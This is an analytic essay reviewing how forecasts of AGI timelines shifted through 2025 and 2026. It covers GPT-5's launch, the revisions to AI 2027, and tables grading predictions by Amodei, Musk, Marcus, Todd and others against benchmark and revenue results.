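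One reader objected, in a comment under *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, that this was true only of the people Toner knew. When someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". But the change also extended beyond Toner's circle. Over five years, according to Ord, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had fallen from about 50 years to about five.

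Toner recalled an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. Erdil, one of the best-known sceptics of 2025, gave a 30% chance that AI would be doing all remote work by 2035.

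## GPT-5 and longer forecasts, August to December 2025

In August 2025, public opinion turned against people who expected AGI within two or three years, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. A White House adviser soon called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", and by December *AI 2027* had moved its forecast back by several years.

### The launch of GPT-5

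Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from its name, which led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-3.5 had been little more than a proof of concept, and GPT-4 had turned it into something businesses could use. Windows Central mentioned comparisons of GPT-5 to a team of PhD-level experts. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

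GPT-5's scores were good but not startling. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported that it got 94.6% on competition mathematics problems from 2025, against 88.9% for o3. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, GPT-5 got 74.9%, against 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The lead on SWE-bench Verified is too small to be meaningful, because OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks, and GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 71% to 76%.

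Independent tests also showed GPT-5 roughly level with its rivals. The forecaster Peter Wildeford (Wildeford, in *GPT-5*) noted that it matched the Google and xAI models on PhD-level science questions and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. It came first on a test of research and analysis, but by less than the margin of error.

The larger gains were in reliability, which is harder to notice in a demonstration. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, when reasoning, was about 80% less likely than o3 to give an answer containing a factual error. When OpenAI asked both models about images it had removed from the prompt, o3 confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This was progress on one of the problems Marcus considered fundamental, but fell well short of solving it.

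The launch went badly. GPT-5 was several models, with a router that decided whether a question needed a quick answer or longer reasoning, so some people judged it by its weaker models. OpenAI also made it the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o, and users complained that the new model was colder. The company brought GPT-4o back, and Altman admitted that it had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). A chatbot's manner has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, but the complaints helped make GPT-5 look like a failure.

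### Was progress slowing?

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told CNBC (2025) that GPT-5 was "incremental, not revolutionary". That was fair relative to o3, released less than four months earlier, but not relative to GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements both times. The comparison can't show that the two leaps were equally large, because Epoch used the tests that were prominent in each period, and people tend to favour tests on which models still have room to improve. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already received most of the improvement gradually.

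GPT-5 was also on METR's trend. At launch METR gave it a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, up from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. The time horizon had doubled every four and a half months, much closer to the fast rate than to the slow one. METR's progress report for that summer (METR, 2025) suggested that AI might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. GPT-5 therefore gave people who had extrapolated METR's graph in March no reason to expect AGI later.

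*AI 2027* predicted that SWE-bench scores would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). This shortfall was a reason to lengthen the forecast. GPT-5 was evidence against the fastest forecasts, but it roughly matched the moderately fast ones.

Marcus argued in the New York Times that GPT-5 showed decisively that scaling had "lost steam". But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, because OpenAI had not made it much bigger than earlier models. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, which they called extremely uncertain, was that no training run since GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had been substantially larger. A pause in building bigger models doesn't show that they would fail, though it is some evidence against Aschenbrenner and Todd's assumption that training runs would keep growing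 quickly.

Marcus clarified that he expected AGI in roughly eight to 15 years, between 2033 and 2040, sooner than many readers of his essay would have guessed.

### Altman and Schmidt

In late August, Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that "the AGI fever is breaking". Goldman's main examples were Altman and Schmidt, but neither had clearly changed his forecast. David Wallace-Wells's New York Times newsletter *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025) had a subtitle predicting that AI might change the world but probably wouldn't remake it.

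When CNBC asked Altman in August whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" and that the definition didn't matter, because of "this continuing exponential of model capability". He had made much the same complaint about the term in January, while predicting that AGI would probably arrive within four years. He conceded that GPT-5 was not AGI by his own standard, since it could not learn continuously, but he still expected AI to make breakthroughs such as new mathematical theorems within about two years.

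Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thought Altman was being vague to avoid regulation. He told Goldman it was like a cocaine salesman saying it was unclear whether cocaine was really a drug. Altman had an interest in keeping the term vague, but he had the same interest in January, when he gave a date.

In April Schmidt had said that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but in August he and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that its timing was "uncertain" and that science had "yet to find a clear path" to it. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* compared their essay with an earlier article in which Schmidt had written that AI as capable as the world's top scientists was likely by the end of the decade. It concluded that he was abandoning a bet.

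However, the essay was mostly about priorities. Schmidt and Xu worried that American companies were so fixed on AGI that they were alienating the public and neglecting uses for the AI they already had, while China was applying its own. Those concerns are compatible with expecting AGI in 2029. In December, Schmidt told a Harvard audience that AI would be able to learn by itself within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He may partly have been describing what he called the "San Francisco Consensus", since he also said "the belief is that this is coming", but the date falls within the range he had given in April.

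### The White House

On 9 August, two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025); date from Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). He rejected the idea of a rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself and leaves the others behind. He wrote that five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another.

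The close race in 2025 is weak evidence about take-off, because both fast and slow forecasts implied one. Nobody prominent had expected a take-off to be under way by August 2025. In *AI 2027*, the feedback loop becomes powerful only in 2027, and the leading company starts just three to nine months ahead. Sacks made a stronger point when he wrote that models still depended on people to set their goals, supply context and check the results repeatedly. He also acknowledged that the race could change.

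His colleague Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser, was less careful, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". GPT-5 was decent evidence for this if "imminent" meant within a few months. But the claims that had annoyed people in Washington were about 2026 to 2029, and no model released in 2025 could disprove them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote at the end of August that he still thought powerful AI was on track to be "buildable" by the end of 2026.

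Clark's date was very doubtful. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that Anthropic's forecast would be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It still expected AI to keep improving. By early 2027, it forecast, AI would complete tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full day more often than not, and might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast.

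Programmable Mutter quotes Graham Webster's interviews in Wired with people who had served under Biden. They told him that key officials had thought AI was nearing an inflection point, and that some believed AGI or a self-improving system might arrive soon. These beliefs were one motive for restricting chip sales to China. The interviews' account weakens Buchanan's claim that the policy needed no assumption about AGI, though the military reasons he gave would still hold if AGI were decades away.

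### Karpathy and Sutskever

Two researchers gave better reasons for caution than GPT-5's reception did. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said on Patel's podcast that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents could not yet replace an employee or an intern because they couldn't remember what people taught them, were bad at operating a computer and were not intelligent enough. He considered these problems hard but solvable, and his intuition after some 15 years in the field was that solving them all would take about a decade.

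That intuition comes partly from his experience at Tesla. Self-driving cars gave nearly perfect demonstration rides years before anyone could sell the service widely. Karpathy said that each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. By that rule, getting a system to succeed nine times in ten is only a quarter of the work of getting it to 99.99%. The argument is strong for jobs in which a mistake can kill someone, but weaker for AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power.

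He had also just written a small program for training a chatbot and had found coding agents little help. They kept misreading his code because it didn't resemble the standard code that was so common in their online training data. He doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research dramatically, since that research consists largely of writing code that nobody has written before. His argument directly challenged the feedback loop in *AI 2027*, but it rested on one programmer's experience with the agents of autumn 2025, and better ones appeared within weeks.

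Sutskever's objection was more fundamental: models generalise much worse than people. In his November interview with Patel, he used this to explain why models could score well on hard tests and still be frustrating to work with. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and then, when told about the second, bring back the first. He suspected that companies were partly to blame because they chose training problems that resembled the tests they wanted to do well on.

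Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, but even more extreme. If he was right, more practice problems would keep raising scores without producing the second student's talent. He concluded that progress needed new ideas and that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research.

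The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this view, but not against the claim that models learn an unfamiliar job more slowly than people do. Sutskever had already voiced similar doubts about pre-training in 2024.

### New dates from the *AI 2027* team

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. In August he moved it to the end of 2029 after talking with Greenblatt, who had just reassessed his own forecast in light of GPT-5. In November Kokotajlo wrote that things "seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave his forecast as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

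The reaction was gleeful. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", and reported that Krishnan was angry about having been misled. But a median of around 2030 with wide uncertainty leaves a substantial chance of AGI before January 2029, when that term ends. The median was also close to Kokotajlo's forecast from November 2020, when he gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a "point of no return" by 2030.

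On 30 December the AI Futures Project published its replacement for the *AI 2027* forecasting model. The new model also begins with METR's trend. The forecaster chooses the time horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder, meaning that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model extends the trend to that point, allowing for AI to speed up research and for companies to run short of chips, money and staff. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best researchers' taste in experiments, and finally how fast AI could improve itself once it no longer needed human researchers.

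With Lifland's central settings, the old model had dated a superhuman coder to January 2027. The new one gave December 2031. The team broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help with research before it becomes a superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
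| New estimates for other settings | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of those five years came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings had predicted. That figure used horizons at 80% reliability, so it did not reflect how well Claude Opus 4.5 had just done at 50%. The team wrote that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

The most important correction concerned diminishing returns. In the old model, an AI that doubled the pace of research would make software improve twice as fast forever, even though discoveries tend to get harder to make. Suppose each halving of the computation a task needs takes 20% more research than the one before. An AI that doubles the pace of research achieves the first halving in half the usual time. But the fifth takes 2.07 times as much research as the first, so even with the AI it takes slightly longer than the first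 would have taken without it.

Kokotajlo went along with the model somewhat against his intuition that an automated coder could not be more than five years away. His median forecast for one was late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032. Kokotajlo also gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

Several newspapers then mixed up these forecasts, including the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Those three compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with the new model's output. They also presented Lifland's settings, the website's default, as Kokotajlo's view. The table lists the milestones separately. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher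 standard than Buchanan's.

| Forecast | Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder | None given | Late 2029 |
| Lifland's median | Automated coder | None given | 2032 |
| Model with Lifland's central settings | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 |

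Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, though a reader who saw "AGI in 2034" would have thought he had moved his date by seven. In his notes, 2034 was when an automated coder would arrive if METR's time horizon kept doubling at a steady rate, which he thought less likely than accelerating growth.

By the end of the year, Lifland's date for AGI was 2035, almost the same as Karpathy's. But the press treated Lifland as a doomsayer who was backing down and Karpathy as reasonable.

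### Evidence and mood

Some of the year's strongest evidence pointed towards shorter timelines. Less than three weeks before it released GPT-5, OpenAI announced that an experimental model, which customers could not use, had achieved a gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad. GPT-5, a model OpenAI could sell cheaply to hundreds of millions of people, was therefore only a partial guide to what the company could build.

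In October, Altman announced that OpenAI's internal goals were to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that the company might totally fail to meet them. A company's goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, since companies often set targets they expect to miss. But the second goal was more than a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone. This suggests that Altman had not given up on short timelines in August. He had replaced a vague term with a more specific one and given it a date.

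Stronger models came out in November. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, at 162 minutes and called it on trend, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general ability had risen almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting around April 2024.

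Kokotajlo knew about the acceleration but expected it to fade. He thought companies had got a temporary boost from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that growth would fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of their training budgets. This was a reasonable guess, but METR's measurements over the following year went against it, and he brought his median for an automated coder forward again in April 2026.

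The change in public opinion was mostly a change in mood. GPT-5 had a grand name and a clumsy launch after a year of inflated promises, and people who had always doubted short timelines found a larger audience. Krishnan's claim of proof went far beyond anything the model had shown. The forecasters had better reasons for moving their dates later. New measurements explain only a small part of that shift. Most of it came from finding mistakes in their earlier forecasting model, so the later dates were already justified in April, before anyone had used GPT-5.

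## The 2025 predictions checked against results, 2026

By December 2026, several of the predictions from early 2025 had reached their deadlines, and the date Anthropic gave for powerful AI was arriving. The fairest way to score them is to take the speaker's words literally and check whether the event happened by the deadline. A firm prediction deserves more credit if it is right, and more blame if it is wrong, than one hedged with "may".

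### Agents at work

Altman thought in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produced. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. That verdict is too harsh for programming but about right for other work.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it advertised with a demonstration of booking a trip online. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that such agents for everyday errands struggled to attract users, as *AI 2027* had predicted. Agents for programmers sold much better. By early September Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

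Models also got much better at operating a computer. According to Epoch AI, the best score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. The median forecaster in a survey had expected 60%. But the best model still failed more than a quarter of the tasks, too many for a clerk to keep a job. There is little sign that agents changed what companies produced in 2025, except perhaps at software firms, and METR couldn't establish in its second trial how much they helped there.

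### 90% of the code

Two months later, Amodei made a firmer prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, settle its overall design and judge whether it was secure.

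He didn't say whose code he meant, and the result depends heavily on that. The figures below come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Fortune (2026), EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* and Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026).

| When | Whose code | AI's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
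| 2025 | Respondents to a survey by Sonar | 42% | Their own estimates, including code that AI only helped with |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | Company statement |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | Redwood Research's estimate for lines merged into shared code |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" | Post by an employee, Boris Cherny |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | Company statement |
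| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Company count of merged lines |
| 2026 | Respondents to a survey by JetBrains | 47% | Survey answers |

Amodei's deadline for AI to be writing 90% of code was September 2025. The prediction was false for the industry as a whole then and, going by the JetBrains survey, still false a year later. The most charitable reading is that he meant only Anthropic, but even there AI was writing about half of the merged code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, and concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements.

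Redwood Research also guessed that the prediction would come true at Anthropic nine to 15 months after he made it, between December 2025 and June 2026, which looks about right. Anthropic describes its May figure as conservative because it can't attribute every line and some of the remaining code is machine-generated. The company's leaders get to 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

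Having AI write 90% of the code doesn't make programmers ten times as productive. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) suggests that AI may write wordier code than people do, and that much of it may be low-stakes code nobody would otherwise have written, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and AI adds 900 lines that are each worth a twentieth as much, AI writes 90% of the code, but the total value rises by only 45%.

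Anthropic's own figures also shrink as the measure broadens. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll, its research staff gave a median estimate of four times as much output, which the company thought was somewhat too high. METR notes that Anthropic put the gain for research and development as a whole at "well short of" twofold.

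### Musk's date and Roose's

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million. Musk never replied. His guess was wrong by any ordinary standard, since the best public model at the end of 2025 still failed half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person about five hours.

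On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old prediction with a later date. The two targets are not quite the same, but Marcus is right that Musk keeps moving the date later. In April 2024 the predicted date was 20 months away. In January 2025 Musk named 2026, and by the end of August 2026 the date was still 16 months away.

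Roose's prediction still has time to come true, because he expected a company to claim AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027". Some academics have already declared that AI has human-level intelligence, but his prediction was about a company. OpenAI now has less reason to make a formal declaration than when Roose wrote, since its contract with Microsoft no longer seems to depend on one. His less explicit expectation, that AGI itself would arrive in about 2026, is close to failing unless AGI is defined generously.

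### Anthropic's date arrives

In its submission to the White House, Anthropic listed four properties that powerful AI would have. A system has to have all four to qualify, however strong it is in any one of them.

| Required property | What AI could do by late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering | Prove famous theorems; beat skilled people at some well-defined research tasks | In mathematics, but not in most disciplines |
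| Using every interface open to a person doing digital work | Browse, write code and operate most programs, with some failures | Largely |
| Working alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks | Complete software tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, half the time | For hours, and sometimes for days |
| Controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Send instructions to machines that accept them | As worded, probably; as a useful skill, unclear |

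Nobel-level ability is the hardest of the four to judge. Any mathematician could build a career on the AI proofs of 2026, but AI has no comparable set of discoveries in biology, where people still have to run the experiments. The evidence from AI research is mixed. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026.

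Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

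Choosing the problem is much of what distinguishes a Nobel laureate from a competent scientist, and Anthropic admits that "large performance gaps" remain there. One of its tests used 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview, shown only the work up to that point, suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time. They are useful for catching an expert's mistakes, but they can't yet replace the expert's judgement. (Another Claude model marked the answers, so neither percentage is very precise.)

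The 27 hours in the table are the time a person would need, whereas Anthropic's definition concerns how long the AI works alone. A model that does three days of human work in two hours meets the spirit of the requirement. Anthropic reports a case like that, in which Claude found the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. But these were many small repairs, so they are weak evidence of whether AI could carry a single complicated project through several weeks of setbacks.

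The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". Brooks set a higher bar than Anthropic, which required only that a model control machines through digital connections. A model can do this by sending the right commands to a laboratory robot that somebody else designed, installed and loaded.

No public model therefore matches the whole description in early December 2026. An unreleased one might come closer, and Anthropic's definition doesn't require a release. How wrong the company was depends on which of its statements is judged. "Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" is hard to disprove because it claims only a possibility. Anthropic's web summary says "we expect", and that prediction will be wrong unless such a system appears by about March 2027. Thebolder claim that it "will be built during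 this Administration" can't be proved wrong until January 2029.

Amodei's remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations are the easiest to score fairly because he gave a probability. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would be as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields within two, three or perhaps four years, or by March 2029 at the latest. He accepted that if progress stopped, people might spend the next ten years laughing at him.

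### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. For each numerical prediction they estimated the pace of progress, where 100% meant on schedule and 50% meant half as fast as predicted. Overall they put the pace at about 65%, which meant that about six months of the predicted progress had occurred in the nine months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2025. In July they reported a preliminary estimate of about 75% from newer data.

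The results behind the single figure varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench was 81% at the end of 2025, still below the scenario's prediction for the middle of the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the mistaken graph that most readers had seen.

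The average also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories before averaging. Treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure. They led with the lower grouped average, which is to their credit because they were grading their own predictions.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to happen later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

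These projections warrant caution because the scored predictions come from the least controversial part of the scenario and mostly extended existing trends by a few months. The grading has hardly begun to test the claim that made *AI 2027* famous, that AI would speed up AI research about fiftyfold by September 2027. On the nearest available measure, how much AI was already speeding up research, actual progress was behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's beginning.

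### Who was too slow

Most other forecasters instead underestimated AI progress, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which reviewed 18 months of predictions on 24 October. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

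His best evidence comes from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. It let him compare his dated forecasts with those of experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
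| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both benchmarks, Todd's forecast was higher than most people's but still much too low. Todd explained that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, unsure which would last. He also said he had misread low scores. On tests like these, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems stuck near the bottom may be about to rise steeply.

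The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. AI solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. One early success can't refute a median forecast, but AI solved hundreds of other open problems in the following weeks, so the forecasters were probably not just unlucky.

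Todd was assessing predictions from his own side of the debate. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was quite likely, critics had accused him of believing company hype, and he now concluded that he had been too cautious. He did publish the predictions he got wrong, and he suspected that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 was too high. But several of his comparisons cover mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced fastest.

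People who looked one year ahead at the start of 2025 did fairly well. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also almost exactly right about research engineering, but too optimistic about SWE-bench. Their only large error in the survey was on a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. The big errors came in longer forecasts, where a mistake about the growth rate has more time to compound.

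Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18. Amodei's 90% prediction fits this rule if he meant Anthropic, but not if he meant everyone. The rule also allows very long delays for longer-range predictions. Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" was about two years away in March 2025. Tripling that gives early 2031, which is later than Kokotajlo's median for AGI after he had lengthened it. That range is too wide to help a reader decide whether to prepare for AGI in this presidential term or the next.

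### The sceptics' record

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and there have been none. This also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a transformation to take decades, but only slightly, because 18 months is too short to test that forecast well.

Marcus took more risks. He published *25 AI Predictions for 2025* at the start of the year and later counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Some of them mattered, including that models would keep inventing facts and that agents would be endlessly hyped but remain unreliable outside narrow uses. Others were very safe, including that copyright lawsuits would continue, that power consumption would rise and that AGI, which hardly anyone but Musk had forecast for 2025, would not arrive that year. With less confidence, he suggested that the valuations of big AI companies might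 start to fall, but OpenAI's rose by two-thirds between April and October.

Marcus's forecasts in his reply to Klein have had mixed results so far. He gave AGI almost no chance of arriving within two to three years, and that forecast can't be settled yet because the period runs to March 2028. He expected some problems to be solved in that time and others not, which looks right so far. He was also confident that AI would not match the best people, which looks misplaced in mathematics. Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in mathematics in July 2025, and it came within about 15 months. Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

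Marcus's most useful prediction is a wager, because he and his opponent, Brundage, agreed on the terms in advance. On 30 December 2024, they named ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

| Level | Tasks |
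|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The very best people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

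At ten-to-one odds, Miles Brundage should accept the bet with Gary Marcus only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17% chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, which would mean an expected loss of about $16,000. The threshold of eight tasks out of ten is also harder to meet than it sounds, because if AI can write neither a Pulitzer-level book nor an Oscar-level screenplay, it has to succeed at every other task, including a Nobel-level discovery.

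On 2 September 2026 Marcus said that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the terms of the bet. The judges are to consider what would be feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, and a task doesn't count as failed merely because nobody has tried it. AI looks close to being able to translate proofs. Marcus and Brundage later proposed testing this task on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and AI would have to succeed on all 20. Many of OpenAI's October results came with proofs in the translated form, but translating any paper a judge picks is harder.

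Marcus also posted his count six days before OpenAI announced its Millennium Prize solution. The judges will have to decide whether a proof can be a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery, and whether AI found it with "little or no human involvement". Even if they say yes to both, Marcus is still more likely to win, because five of the six easier tasks, all but the video game, require AI to be reliable or to avoid fabrication, and models still make things up. The judges may take months to decide, so Brundage may not know until well into 2028 which charity gets his money.

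## Forecasts shorten again, January to December 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland ended 2025 expecting AGI later than they had that spring. During 2026 they moved their dates earlier again, and by November they thought AI would probably take over AI research within about a year. Patel, who had argued for longer timelines, shortened his own the same week. Erdil still disagreed with them, but he also named an earlier date than before.

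Amodei had never lengthened his forecast. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI might be only one to two years away. At Davos that month he shared a stage with Hassabis, who kept to roughly even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. They differed mainly over how far AI could speed up its own development, which was also the subject of most changes of mind that year. Amodei expected models that were good at coding and AI research to help build their successors, which would then build the next models faster. Hassabis thought it was not yet clear whether that loop could run without people.

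### April and August

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave METR's new measurements as a main reason in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had been assuming that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

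Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of the change in his forecast came from his impression of one model rather than from the trend.

He and his co-authors gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated research even sooner. According to Futu, Anthropic co-founder Clark posted in May that there was a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, by the end of 2028.

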